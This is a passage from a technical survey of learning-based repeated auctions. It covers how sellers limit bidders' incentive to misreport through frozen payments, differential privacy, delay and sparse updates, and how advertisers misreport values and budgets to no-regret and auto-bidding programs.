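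With M near √T, regret under truthful reports is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors and for a fixed number of producers and contexts. After M rounds, the payment errors are about 1/√M, or T^(−1/4), and Chen and colleagues prove that the average gain from misreporting is at most of this order per round. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, regret is 1,000, but a producer might gain 0.03 per round by misreporting, or over 30,000 in total. The regret bound assumes truthful reports, so it doesn't cover the case where producers misreport to get this gain.

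The bound on the gain from misreporting also depends on several assumptions. The initial rounds must include enough observations of every producer in every context. In each context, the best choice must beat the next best by at least about T^(−3/8), which is roughly 0.006 for a million rounds, ignoring constants. Chen and colleagues show that such a gap is likely if values and costs vary smoothly at random. Producers must also keep their reports fixed during the auction, and their reports must not affect which contexts arise.

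They also prove that this trade-off is unavoidable with frozen payments. Up to constants and logarithms, any such mechanism with regret near √T must let some producer gain a total of T^(3/4) by lying. A longer exploration phase makes the payments more accurate but increases regret. When the length of that phase, M, reaches T^(2/3), both regret and the possible gain are of order T^(2/3). The platform might then prefer to stop learning after the exploration phase, since its regret would be of the same order and producers would have no reason to lie.

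Chen and colleagues tested the mechanism in a simulation with three producers and three contexts. To see how much misreporting could matter, they also searched for strategic reports, giving the producers more information than real producers would have. The table shows average regret.

| Rounds | Frozen payments, truthful reports | Frozen payments, strategic reports | Explore-then-commit, truthful reports |
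|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 370 | 805 | 712 |
| 200,000 | 451 | 455 | 1,786 |
| 1,000,000 | 528 | 531 | 5,235 |

Strategic reports more than doubled regret in the shortest auctions, though results varied widely between runs. They made almost no difference in the longer ones. The search considered only reports spaced 0.1 apart, so it could easily have missed small lies that are profitable when payments are slightly inaccurate.

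A designer can easily let bids affect the learning process by accident. Chen and colleagues point out this problem in a 2026 proof by Patra and colleagues for an auction that selects language-model providers. The proof treats the estimated values as independent of the bids, but the bids help determine which providers the auction explores. The auction may still be approximately truthful.

### Values that bidders discover later

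In all these models, bidders know their value per click or their cost from the start. But a company renting computing power may not know what a faster service is worth until it has used it. *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback* (Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) studies customers who report a noisy measure of their value after each round. The seller uses these reports to set later allocations and prices. Customers have more opportunities to manipulate the auction than they would with a single bid, because they can lie in any round and the seller has no clicks to check their reports against.

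The seller tries to imitate the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which maximizes welfare and charges each customer the loss their presence causes to the others. Kandasamy and colleagues measure how far the seller falls short of VCG in welfare, in the customers' utility and in the seller's own utility. Even if every customer reports honestly, at least one of these shortfalls must be of order T^(2/3) over T rounds in the worst case. To set the right prices, the seller has to learn what the best allocation would be without each customer, which takes more exploration than finding the best allocation for everyone.

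Their algorithm nearly achieves this rate and has two versions. If the seller uses only data from dedicated exploration rounds to choose allocations, a customer can gain at most about T^(2/3) by lying, whatever the others do. That is about 0.01 per round over a million rounds, ignoring constants. But an honest customer could lose a similar amount by taking part. If the seller uses all the data, an honest customer's possible loss falls to about √T, but the limit on the gain from lying then holds only when the other customers are honest.

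## Limiting how much one bid can change later prices

A seller can remove the reward for lying by setting each bidder's reserve price from other people's bids, but this requires comparable bidders. Many sellers don't need to remove the reward entirely. If each bid has only a small effect on later prices, and a false bid costs the bidder something in the current auction, bidders will stay close to the truth, and small misbids will reduce revenue only slightly.

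### Influence and cost

Suppose one bidder arrives in each round and bids without seeing the price, which the seller has already set. The bidder buys if the bid is at least as high as the price. Since the bid can't affect the current price, lying can help the bidder only by changing later prices. Let δ be the most that one bid can change this bidder's expected utility in any one later round, and let H be the bidder's effective horizon, counting only the rounds in which they take part. The bidder then gains at most δH by lying.

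To make lies costly, the seller posts a uniformly random price between 0 and 1 with probability ε. A bidder with value v who bids v − Δ misses a profitable purchase whenever the random price falls between the two. This happens with probability Δ, and the missed profit averages Δ/2. A bidder who bids v + Δ overpays by the same average amount with the same probability. Misbidding by Δ therefore costs εΔ²/2, and it can pay only if

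Δ < √(2δH/ε).

When 5 percent of rounds use random prices, with H = 100 and δ = 10⁻⁶, no bidder gains from a bid that differs from their true value by more than about 0.063.

When values are uniform on [0,1], a random price earns 1/6 on average instead of 1/4, so using random prices in 5 percent of rounds lowers average revenue by about 0.004. If every bidder also underbids by the full 0.063, the seller's best price on those bids is 0.47 and revenue falls by another 0.03, or about 12 percent.

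Raising ε makes lying cost the bidder more but uses up more rounds. In the worst case, the two losses together are about ε + √(2δH/ε) per round. The total is smallest at ε = (δH/2)^(1/3), where it equals 3ε. To halve the loss, the seller has to cut δH to an eighth, which is why strong guarantees of this kind need so much data.

*Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders* (Huang, Liu and Wang, 2018) gives an example of a seller who neither limits a bid's influence on later prices nor makes false bids costly. The seller first posts a price of 0.5, then always posts the price that would have earned the most on past bids. Bidders can calculate each price in advance. Those who value the item at less than the price lose nothing by bidding zero, and those who want to buy can bid exactly the price. The first bid alone determines the second price, and prices may end up close to zero.

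A seller could also leave out the random prices and rely on δH being small. Truthful bidding is then an approximate equilibrium, but a bidder might still bid far from their true value to gain up to δH.

### Large samples

One bid should have little effect on a price computed from a great many bids. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Empirical Revenue Maximization Algorithm with Endogenous Sampling*, Deng, Lavi and colleagues (2020) work out how small that effect is under empirical revenue maximization (ERM), which posts the price that would have earned the most on a sample of bids. The seller sorts N bids from highest to lowest, multiplies each by its rank, and picks the bid with the largest product as the price. For bids of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, the products are 0.9, 1.2, 1.5 and 0.8, so the price is 0.5. The seller excludes the top few ranks because one enormous bid could otherwise set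 the price by itself.

The histogram method, which is ERM on a moving window of bids, failed against a bidder who supplied half the bids in the window. Deng and colleagues consider a bidder who supplies only m of the N bids, and measure the largest percentage by which this bidder can cut the price, averaged over the other bids.

Suppose N bids follow the uniform distribution exactly, except that m of them come from a bidder with values near 1. If this bidder bids 1/2 − x every time, a price of 1/2 loses m sales, which lowers revenue by m/(2N) per bid. A price of 1/2 − x keeps those sales and earns only x² less per bid than the original maximum. The seller switches to the lower price if x² is below about m/(2N). With one bid in 10,000, the bidder can lower the price by 1.4 percent, from 0.500 to 0.493, because revenue is nearly flat around its peak.

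For distributions whose hazard rate never falls, Deng and colleagues prove that the average cut is at most of order m/√N, up to logarithmic factors. If values only have to lie between 1 and some maximum D, the order is m^(2/3)/N^(1/3), multiplied by a power of D. Both results require m to be small compared with √N. The logarithmic factors are large enough that, with log³N and a hidden constant of 1, the first bound exceeds 100 percent until N reaches about 25 million. The bound shows how quickly a bidder's influence fades as N grows, but gives little idea of how large that influence is in an ordinary sample.

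The seller can apply ERM in two phases. In the first, the seller runs T₁ auctions under a fixed truthful rule, such as a second-price auction without a reserve. The seller then computes one common reserve from those bids and uses it in all the remaining auctions. Bids in the second phase don't affect later prices, so bidders can gain from misreporting only in the first. A bidder's possible gain is roughly the price cut they can cause, multiplied by the number of second-phase auctions they enter.

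The first phase must be long enough to limit each bidder's influence on the learned reserve, but lengthening it delays the use of that reserve. If hazard rates never fall and each bidder enters a fixed number of auctions, a first phase of about T^(3/5) auctions gives regret of the same order, assuming truthful bids. For a million auctions, ignoring constants and logarithms, the first phase would last about 4,000 auctions and each bidder's possible gain would be of order 0.016. For general bounded values, the first phase has to be much longer than D¹¹ times the fifth power of the number of auctions a bidder enters, where D is the ratio of the highest value to the lowest. If D is 2 and each bidder enters ten auctions, the first phase has to be much longer than 200 million auctions.

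Deng and colleagues impose no penalty on misbids. They assume bidders will bid truthfully once they know lying can gain them almost nothing. In return, the method is very simple, and it works even when values have no upper limit.

### Noise

Large samples limit a bidder's influence only on average over the other bids. By adding random noise to its records, a seller can limit it for every possible set of bids. The standard for measuring this protection is differential privacy, which researchers developed to keep individuals' data confidential. An algorithm A is differentially private if changing one person's record barely changes the probability of any result. Formally, for any two sets of records D and D′ that differ in one entry, and any set S of results,

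Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^κ · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + ν,

where κ and ν are small numbers. In an auction, each bid is a record. If κ is 0.01 and ν is negligible, a price with a 10 percent chance after one bid has at most a 10.1 percent chance after any other. A bidder's expected utility from later rounds then changes by at most about 1 percent, so κ does the work of δ.

Huang and colleagues apply this to a seller who chooses from a grid of prices spaced α apart. The seller keeps a running total of what each price would have earned on past bids, adds noise, and posts the price with the highest noisy total. With probability α, the seller posts a random price from the grid instead.

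A bid from the first round enters every later total, so hiding it in each one separately would take noise that grows with √T, where T is the number of rounds. The seller instead stores sums over blocks of rounds whose lengths are powers of two. After 14 rounds, for example, the total is the sum of the blocks 1–8, 9–12 and 13–14. Each bid enters only about log₂ T blocks, and each total combines at most about log₂ T of them. For a million rounds, log₂ T is about 20, so a fixed amount of noise in each block is nearly enough.

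Privacy alone does not limit what a bidder can gain, because its definition compares two sets of records that differ in a single bid. A lie today changes tomorrow's prices, and strategic bidders may respond with different bids, so the records could soon differ in many places. Huang and colleagues solve this by treating everything after today as a calculation that starts from the noisy block sums. Today's bid can affect other bidders only through those sums, because they never see the bid or its outcome. For any fixed plan for the later rounds, the bidder's expected utility is therefore nearly the same whether or not they lie today. This proof fails if bidders can watch rounds they don't take part in.

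Suppose each bidder joins at most τ rounds. On this grid, misbidding by more than 2α costs a bidder at least α³/2 and gains them less than 2κτ in later rounds. Setting κ = α³/(4τ) therefore keeps every equilibrium bid within 2α of the bidder's value. The noise must also be small compared with the revenue differences between prices, which requires at least about τ/α⁴ rounds. With α = 0.05 and τ = 100, that is 16 million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. In general, regret is of order τ^(1/4)·T^(3/4).

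If bidders are impatient, T_γ replaces τ. For the advertiser with 1,000 auctions a day, whose T_γ is over 1,400, the seller needs about 230 million rounds. An exchange that sells to many such advertisers can reach this number in a day, but a seller with only one would need more than 600 years. The proof assumes no distribution of values, so they can be arbitrary and differ from round to round.

With several bidders per round, one person's bid can also affect whether someone else wins, and the loser may bid differently afterwards. The seller then needs joint differential privacy, meaning that a bidder's bid barely affects what everyone else receives and pays. An ordinary auction for one item can't meet this condition, because a single bid often decides who loses. Huang and colleagues therefore sell many copies in each round. With n bidders, they need at least about √n/α³ copies. For α = 0.1,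 this is fewer copies than bidders only if more than a million people bid in each round.

In *Learning Auctions with Robust Incentive Guarantees*, Abernethy, Cummings and colleagues extend the method to bidders from different populations, such as large and small advertisers. The seller keeps a noisy histogram of each population's bids and runs the Myerson auction as if these histograms were the true distributions. The auction is truthful within each round. If no bidder takes part in more than k rounds and values are at most 1, a bidder can gain at most about 2kκ by lying when the others are truthful.

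With κ = 1/√T, revenue regret under truthful bidding is of order √T for a fixed number of populations, apart from a small rounding loss. Over a million rounds, a bidder who takes part 100 times could gain at most 0.2 in total. The exponent is better than in T^(3/4) because the guarantee is weaker, so this seller doesn't have to punish misbids. In NeurIPS's published reviews of the paper (2019), one reviewer points out that this guarantee may not be enough, because privacy limits both what a bidder loses and what they gain by telling the truth. Many small and obvious gains from misbidding could therefore still undermine the auction.

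Abernethy and colleagues address this with a second mechanism, in which the seller sometimes runs an auction where any lie leaves the bidder worse off. The seller also randomizes who wins and what they pay, so that bidders learn little about one another. In an exact equilibrium, bids are then close to values. This result assumes that the distribution of equilibrium bids changes little from round to round, which the seller cannot directly enforce. Revenue also stays a small constant amount below the optimum in each round, however long the auction runs.

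### Noise in small markets

Privacy protects a seller poorly when one bidder supplies most of the bids. In *Revenue-Incentive Tradeoffs in Dynamic Reserve Pricing*, Deng, Lahaie and colleagues (2021) study patient bidders in such markets, where the seller sets each bidder's reserve price from that bidder's own bids in the previous stage. They ask how much incentive to shade bids the seller has to accept for a given amount of revenue, rather than trying to eliminate that incentive.

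Under a linear policy, one whose reserve scales with the bids, a bidder who scales all bids down by a small fraction x saves x times the reserve whenever it sets the price. This adds up to x times the revenue that the seller earns from the reserve, while the losses from missed items are again only of order x². Deng and colleagues therefore obtain an exact relation,

incentive index = 1 − (revenue from the reserve)/(value of the items won),

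where the value of the items won refers to the stage in which the bidder shades. An index of 1 means no incentive to scale bids up or down, and a first-price auction has an index of 0. For a lone bidder with uniform values, who wins every item in a first stage without a reserve, a later reserve of 0.5 gives an index of 0.50. A reserve of 0.2 gives 0.68, but earns 0.16 instead of 0.25.

To do better, the seller can choose randomly among several reserves, with probabilities that depend on what each would have earned. The best-known such rule is the exponential mechanism from differential privacy, which makes a reserve's probability proportional to e raised to a multiple of its revenue. With candidate reserves of 0.2 and 0.5 and a multiple of 10, the seller picks the higher one 71 percent of the time. If the bidder halves every bid, both reserves and their revenues halve, and the probability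 of the higher reserve drops to 61 percent, which gives the bidder an extra reward for shading.

If the exponent is instead minus 0.5 divided by the revenue, the probability of the higher reserve rises from 75 to 90 percent when the bidder halves every bid, which offsets part of what the bidder gains from lower reserves. Deng and colleagues compared rules of both kinds on more than 100,000 auction records for one bidder and one publisher. The exponential mechanism had the worst trade-off on these data, and rules that respond in the opposite way did considerably better. The ranking reverses for a log-normal distribution shifted upward by 1, because revenue then mostly falls as the reserve rises.

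The index measures only small, uniform scaling of bids, so a policy with a high index might still reward a bidder for imitating a different distribution. An extreme version of these rules can also make overbidding profitable.

### Delay

An impatient bidder cares less about a price change the later it comes. The seller can use this by waiting before applying what the bids reveal, as the Phased algorithm does for a single buyer. The policies in *Dynamic Incentive-aware Learning* also use this kind of delay, in second-price auctions where the items differ. A bidder's value for an item is a weighted sum of the item's d observed features, such as the user's location or the website, plus random noise. The weights differ between bidders, and the seller must learn these weights in order to set personal reserves.

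The simplest policy, CORP, divides time into episodes that double in length. The seller estimates every bidder's weights at the start of an episode, using only data from the previous one, and keeps those estimates until the episode ends. The seller explores in randomly chosen rounds.

The delay confines large misbids to the end of each episode. Suppose there is a lone bidder with γ = 0.9, for whom all future rounds together are worth at most 10. If the seller posts random prices in 5 percent of rounds, misbidding by more than 0.01 costs the bidder at least 0.0000025. Misbidding j rounds before the end of an episode gains at most 10·0.9^j, which is less than this cost when j is 145 or more. Misbids larger than 0.01 can therefore occur only in the last 145 rounds, which make up 14 percent of a 1,024-round episode and about 0.01 percent of a million-round episode.

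CORP also removes the incentive for many lies that would not reduce the bidder's profit in the current auction. The seller estimates the weights from who won and at what price, not from the bids. If a bidder with value 0.8 faces a price of 0.5 and bids 0.6, they win and pay 0.5, just as they would with a truthful bid, and the seller learns the same thing. A lie can influence the estimates only if it makes the bidder lose a profitable item or buy an overpriced one.

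Regret depends mainly on what the seller knows about the noise in bidders' values:

- If the seller knows its distribution, CORP has regret of order log²T, for a fixed number of bidders and features.
- If the distribution is fixed but unknown, and belongs to a known family such as the normal distributions, a variant called CORP-II has regret of order √T.
- If the distribution changes over time, a third policy, SCORP, has regret of order T^(2/3). Its benchmark is a seller who knows the bidders' weights and sets the safest reserves for a known range of noise distributions.

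All three rates require γ to stay well below 1. In CORP's bound, the extra regret from strategic behaviour is of order log²T/log²(1/γ). For the advertiser with 1,000 auctions a day, if the constant is 1, this term exceeds the number of rounds played for the first 880 million rounds, or about 2,400 years.

Delay is harder to arrange when today's sale changes what later items are worth. An advertiser who has spent most of a budget will bid less, and the order in which an auction house sells antiques can affect their prices. In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach in Multi-Phase Second-Price Auction Design*, Ai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) model a seller in this setting who chooses the next item and each bidder's reserve price. The seller learns over K episodes, each a sequence of L auctions.

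In CORP's setting, new items arrive independently of what the seller does, so a longer episode brings more information about all kinds of items. In the model of Ai and colleagues, the seller's choices determine which situations arise. The seller may learn nothing about better policies from a long run under a poor one, so it can't simply double the waiting time. Their algorithm, CLUB, changes the policy only occasionally and inserts "buffer periods" between the bids and the policy they influence, so a bidder who lies just before an update still has to wait for the reward.

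Over K episodes of L auctions each, CLUB has regret of order L^(5/2)·√K if the seller knows the noise distribution, and L³·√K if not. No algorithm can improve on the √K growth for this class of problems, even with honest bidders. As L increases, both bounds grow faster than the number of auctions. For a million episodes of ten auctions each, the first bound is about 3 percent of the number of auctions, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 100 auctions per episode, it equals the number of auctions, so it no longer guarantees anything.

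### A secret sample of bids

Huh and Kandasamy (2025), in *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing*, limit each bid's influence on later prices by ignoring most bids. In their Sparse Update Mechanism, the seller posts a random price with probability ε and otherwise follows a standard learning algorithm. After each bid, the seller tosses a private coin and passes the bid to the algorithm only with a small probability ρ, so bidders never know which bids the algorithm uses.

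Utility in a round lies between −1 and 1, so a bid that counts can change a bidder's discounted future utility by at most 2γ/(1 − γ). A bidder therefore gains at most 2ργ/(1 − γ) on average by lying, and loses more than that to the random prices if the bid is far from their true value.

The proof considers a bidder whose plan includes a bid too far from their value. The bidder could instead bid truthfully, then follow the rest of the plan as if they had made the original bid. If the seller ignores the bid, nothing else changes, because no other bidder saw it. If the seller uses the bid, the bidder's later loss is at most the amount above. The bidder therefore gains more now by bidding truthfully than they can lose later, so the original plan wasn't optimal.

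This reasoning applies in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every combination of plans in which no bidder gains by changing only their own plan. A repeated auction can have many equilibria, and a proof that one of them is nearly truthful is of little use if bidders settle on another. Huh and Kandasamy note that it is unclear whether the earlier methods based on privacy protect the seller in every equilibrium. Their 2024 paper combined a weakly private learning algorithm with a mechanism that penalizes lies. Their 2025 version needs no privacy property and works with any no-regret algorithm for choosing among a finite set of pricing rules.

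Under this guarantee, the seller can learn from only a tiny fraction of bids. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, Huh and Kandasamy's formula for ρ gives about one bid in 147 million. Their constants are conservative, but even under the simple calculation above, the seller can learn from only one bid in 288,000 to keep misbids to at most 0.05.

In their model, the seller sets prices using a linear formula in the item's features. Regret is measured against the best fixed formula of this kind, and the sequence of items and values can be arbitrary. For any fixed ε, regret is of order εT plus a term that grows like √T. The running time is of order (T/ε) raised to a multiple of 1/ε², so halving ε roughly quadruples the exponent. With ε = 0.1, each candidate rule may combine up to 25,600 past items, which makes the full algorithm impractical.

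The computation is slow because of the features, not because of strategic bidding. Huh and Kandasamy prove that, even with truthful bids, no fast algorithm restricted to such formulas can make regret grow more slowly than T, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. Without features, the seller can quickly compare a short list of prices. Their regret bound is then of order T^(4/5) for a fixed γ, compared with T^(3/4) for Huang and colleagues' private pricing. The noise in private pricing blurs each bid slightly but lets the seller use all of them, while sampling discards most bids.

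### How the methods compare

The regret rates below omit logarithmic factors and treat quantities such as the number of bidders and γ as fixed, unless they appear in the formula.

| Method | Main assumptions | Regret | Running time | What the bidders do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-phase ERM, from Deng and colleagues (2020) | Values from one distribution with a non-falling hazard rate; few auctions per bidder | T^(3/5), if bids are truthful | Very fast | Gain little by lying |
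| Private pricing, from Huang and colleagues | Arbitrary values; few rounds per bidder, or discounting | T^(3/4) | Fast | Bid near their values in equilibrium |
| Private Myerson auction, from Abernethy and colleagues | A fixed distribution for each population; few rounds per bidder | √T plus a rounding loss, if bids are truthful | Polynomial | Gain little by lying; near-truthful equilibrium in the second version, with a constant loss per round |
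| CORP, CORP-II and SCORP, from *Dynamic Incentive-aware Learning* | Values linear in features; discounting | log²T, √T or T^(2/3) | One estimation per episode | Maximize discounted utility; bound allows for their lies |
| CLUB, from Ai and colleagues | Past sales affect values; known limit on γ | L^(5/2)·√K or L³·√K | Polynomial | Bid approximately truthfully |
| Sparse Update Mechanism, from Huh and Kandasamy | Arbitrary values and features; known limit on γ | εT plus order √T, for fixed ε | Polynomial for fixed ε, but impractical | Bid near their values in every Nash equilibrium |

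These rates use different benchmarks, so a smaller exponent doesn't always mean more revenue. CORP's benchmark is the best personal reserve for each item, while Huang and colleagues use one fixed price for everyone. An exchange with millions of similar, infrequent bidders could reasonably use two-phase ERM. If it also wanted protection against bidders who pursue small gains, it would have to add random prices, which would reduce its revenue.

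### Coalitions and false accounts

The bound on misbids assumes that each bidder cares only about their own later prices. If ten bidders share their profits, a lie by one of them can benefit all ten, and the coalition's horizon is ten times as long. In the first example, the largest profitable misbid rises from 0.063 to 0.20. Deng and colleagues' analysis of ERM covers such groups because m can count the bids of everyone who lies. The bound on the price cut then grows in proportion to the size of the group, or to its 2/3 power when values are only assumed to be bounded.

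False accounts weaken the guarantees because a seller can count the rounds each account enters but may not know who controls the account. Suppose the seller assumes nobody takes part more than 100 times, but one company or demand-side platform enters 5,000 rounds through 50 accounts. The limit on misbids in the example becomes 0.45, so a bid of 0.35 for an item worth 0.80 would be within the limit.

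Accounts that exist only to send false signals are harder to deter than real buyers, because they have no profitable purchases to lose. Suppose honest bidders have uniform values and the price is 0.5. A bidder with value 0.8 who bids 0.3 gives up a profit of 0.3. A false account that bids 0.3 loses money only when a random price below 0.3 forces it to buy something it can't use, which costs an average of 0.002 per bid. If such bids make up 12 percent of the sample, a price of 0.3 appears to earn more than a price of 0.5, and an ERM seller will switch to it. Random prices hardly deter these accounts, so the seller has to rely on each account having little influence and on false accounts being expensive to create in large numbers.

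### Patient bidders

Amin and colleagues' lower bound still applies to all of these methods when a lone buyer takes part in every round and doesn't discount the future. For the seller to learn anything, the buyer's T bids must together be able to move the price substantially, such as from 0.25 to 0.75. Each bid then moves the price by at least 0.5/T on average, and the change can last for up to T rounds. So δH stays near 0.5 however long the auction runs, and no penalty the seller can afford outweighs it.

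A large market avoids the problem because each buyer supplies only a small share of the bids, and discounting avoids it because a change that lasts for T rounds is worth only about T_γ to the buyer. Deng, Lahaie and colleagues doubt that sellers can rely on either. They say that a few large advertisers provide most of the competition for many ad slots and probably care as much about long-run profit as about the current auction.

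## Misreporting to bidding software that learns

Many advertisers now leave bidding to a program. They tell it what a click or a sale is worth to them, or give it a budget or a target return, and it learns how to bid from the results of earlier auctions. The platform that runs the auctions often supplies the program. An advertiser may gain by misleading their own program, even if the seller fixes the auction rule in advance and learns nothing from the bids.

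### Why the losing program stops adjusting

In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) study two advertisers who each report a value once to a bidding program. The two programs then compete in a long series of second-price auctions, each trying to maximize profit as if the reported value were true. Both programs are no-regret learners relative to the best fixed bid. Kolumbus and Nisan cite evidence from large ad auctions that real bids are largely consistent with this kind of learning.

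The main example is the multiplicative-weights algorithm. The program starts with an equal weight on every possible bid up to the reported value, and chooses each bid with probability proportional to its weight. After each auction, it multiplies every bid's weight by e^(ηu), where u is the utility that bid would have earned and η is a small learning rate, typically about 1/√T for T rounds.

Suppose the reported values are 1 and 0.5. If both programs learned to bid truthfully, the winner would pay 0.5. In Kolumbus and Nisan's simulation, the winner pays about 0.27 on average.

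The program with the higher value soon learns to bid above 0.5 almost every time, because those bids always win and lower ones sometimes lose. From then on, the other program loses whatever it bids. All its bids earn zero, so their weights stop changing, and its bids remain spread between 0 and 0.5, with slightly more weight on the higher ones. The winner pays whichever of these bids the other program makes.

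Running more auctions doesn't help. The winning program takes roughly 1/η rounds to abandon its low bids, and each of those rounds changes the losing program's weights by a factor of at most e^η, so the total change stays below a constant factor however many rounds follow. Truthful bidding is still optimal for the losing program, but no better than any other bid it could make.

This gives advertisers a reason to exaggerate. An advertiser with value 0.4 whose rival reports 0.5 will lose every auction if it reports truthfully. If it reports 1, it wins nearly every auction at an average price of about 0.27, for a profit of about 0.13 per win. The rival can't profitably retaliate, because it would have to report more than 1 to win. The first advertiser's program would then lose with bids spread between 0 and 1, so the rival would pay an average price of at least about 0.5, which is all the item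 is worth to it.

Exaggerating more lowers the price further. A program with a very high reported value rarely bids below 0.5 even at the start, so the other program gets hardly any feedback before its weights freeze, and the price approaches half the losing report. An advertiser therefore does best to exaggerate as much as possible, provided the rival's report is less than about twice the advertiser's own value. The losing advertiser earns nothing with any losing report, so it has no particular reason to report its true value. Kolumbus and Nisan conclude that revenue is hard to predict, since a losing report of 0.2 would lower the price to about 0.1.

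If advertisers can also pay one another outside the auction, the seller may earn even less. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) proves that when regret-minimizing programs bid in second-price auctions, the advertisers using them can always gain from such payments, which can reduce the seller's revenue to zero.

### First-price auctions

When winners pay their own bids, a program that wins easily at 0.8 earns more by bidding 0.6, so it learns to lower its bids until they are close to the rival's value. If it bids less than that, the rival's program starts winning at a profit and learns to bid more. With values of 1 and 0.5, the price settles near 0.5, as it would in a second-price auction with truthful bidders. Reporting a value of 1 no longer helps an advertiser whose true value is 0.4, because the advertiser would win every auction at about 0.5 and lose about 0.1 each time.

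Kolumbus and Nisan prove this for "mean-based" programs, which rarely choose a bid that has performed clearly worse than another. Multiplicative weights is one example. They show that if two such programs settle into a stable pattern of bids, the one with the higher value wins and pays approximately the other's value, so truthful reporting is optimal up to a vanishing loss. The programs settle in their simulations, but Kolumbus and Nisan don't prove that this always happens.

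The no-regret property alone isn't enough. Suppose two advertisers each value an item at 1, and their programs always bid the same amount as each other, cycling through 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73. The average price is 0.46, yet neither program could have done better with a fixed bid. Programs that follow this schedule, and switch to ordinary learning if the other one deviates, would satisfy the no-regret condition while keeping the price below half the item's value.

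Advertisers also have reason to misreport their values when a first-price auction sells two ad spaces at once. In Kolumbus and Nisan's example, both advertisers value a click at 1, and the lower space gets half as many clicks as the upper one. In equilibrium, one advertiser reports the highest possible value and the other reports about 0.54. The seller gets 11 percent of the welfare, compared with 31 percent under truthful reports, and the advertisers keep the rest. Each advertiser would rather be the one who exaggerates, but both lose money if both do it. These figures come from a formula that closely fits the simulations but has no full proof.

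### Random allocation as a lesson for the loser

A different deterministic auction would not solve the problem. In *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024) extend the second-price result to essentially all deterministic auctions that are truthful in a single round. They also find that if the losing program's learning rate is far higher than the winner's, its bids reach its true value before the winner stops making low bids. Otherwise its average bid stays below its value. Neither advertiser knows beforehand who will lose, so the faster program will often be the winner's.

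Their remedy is to give the losing program some feedback by occasionally letting it win. In what they call the staircase auction, the seller picks one of two bidders at random and gives that bidder the item with probability equal to the bid b. The payment rule that makes this truthful charges each bidder b²/4 on average. A bidder with value v then earns

vb/2 − b²/4,

which is (v − b)²/4 less than a truthful bid would earn. Every false bid has a cost, whatever the rival does, so the losing program continues to learn.

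The staircase auction earns less than a second-price auction because it often gives the item to the wrong bidder or to nobody. With truthful bids and values of 1 and 0.5, it earns 0.31 per round, compared with 0.50. The seller therefore runs it with only a small probability q, and otherwise runs an ordinary second-price auction. As the number of rounds grows, q can shrink to zero and the programs still learn to bid the values reported to them. Advertisers then effectively face a second-price auction, and the gain from misreporting tends to zero.

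Aggarwal and colleagues measure the seller's loss against the revenue of a second-price auction with truthful bids. Using the staircase with probability q loses about qT in revenue over T rounds. Programs with a learning rate of 1/√T need about √T/q rounds to learn, because only a fraction q of rounds give useful feedback. The sum qT + √T/q is smallest when q is T^(−1/4), which makes the total loss of order T^(3/4). If the seller must use the same truthful auction in every round, no other choice gives a loss of lower order.

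A seller who can change the auction once does much better by running only the staircase auction for roughly the first √T rounds, then switching permanently to the second-price auction. The losing program's weights freeze again after the switch, but by then they are concentrated on its true value. The loss falls to order √T, the lowest possible order even for a seller who uses a different auction every round. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the loss is 1,000 instead of about 32,000. The seller has to fix the time of the switch in advance so that bids can't influence it.

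These orders leave out the effect of the number of possible bids. With Δ price steps between 0 and 1, missing the true value by one step lowers a bidder's payoff by only about 1/(4Δ²) in the staircase auction, so programs take a long time to distinguish neighbouring bids. The full bound is of order Δ²√T. With 100 price steps, it guarantees nothing until after about 100 million rounds.

The analysis also assumes two bidders whose values stay the same and whose programs are told what every possible bid would have earned. If values change from round to round, the usual loser sometimes wins. Aggarwal and colleagues cite earlier work showing that programs then do learn to bid truthfully in ordinary second-price auctions. Extra randomness is most useful where the same bidder would otherwise keep winning.

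### Misreported budgets and targets

Advertisers often give their program a budget or a target cost per acquisition instead of a value. The target is the most they are willing to pay on average for a sale or sign-up. The program then tries to win as much value as it can within that limit, an arrangement called auto-bidding.

*Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2024) models misreporting in two stages. Advertisers first report their limits, and their programs then adjust bids until they reach an equilibrium, where no program can win more within its limit. An auction is auto-bidding incentive compatible if an advertiser does best by reporting its true limit, whichever equilibrium follows. A false report can change the whole equilibrium because rivals' programs also respond to it.

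One might expect that an advertiser who reports a smaller budget could never win more. Alimohammadi and colleagues disprove this with an example of two advertisers and four impressions sold in separate second-price auctions:

| | Impression 1 | Impression 2 | Impression 3 | Impression 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 2.1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Value to B | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |

A has a budget of 20 and B has 49. Each program multiplies all its values by a single number to get its bids. If both report truthfully, one equilibrium has multipliers of 0.70 for A and 0.91 for B. A wins the first two impressions, worth 42.1, and pays 19.11.

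If A reports a budget of only 10, one equilibrium has multipliers of 1 for A and about 0.22 for B. A now wins the first three impressions, worth 72.1, and pays 10. A's higher bids make the third impression too expensive for B, who would have to pay 50 for the last two together. B's program wins only the fourth impression, and its low bids make the other three cheap for A.

Similar examples exist for cost targets. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that neither first-price nor second-price auctions are auto-bidding incentive compatible for either kind of limit. They prove the same for any other auction that is truthful in a single round, treats bidders alike and gives the same allocation when all bids double. With two advertisers, they find that truthful reporting is optimal in both first-price and second-price auctions if the advertisers' values for different impressions are similar enough,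 so advertisers who compete closely for every impression have less to gain from misreporting.

In this example, the effect of A's lie depends on which equilibrium the programs reach. A's better outcome is also an equilibrium when A reports the true budget of 20. Alimohammadi and colleagues describe that outcome as the only possible allocation after the lower report. But multipliers of 0.54 for A and 1.1 for B also form an equilibrium with either report, and A then wins only the first impression. So A might gain a lot from the lie, gain nothing, or end up worse off.

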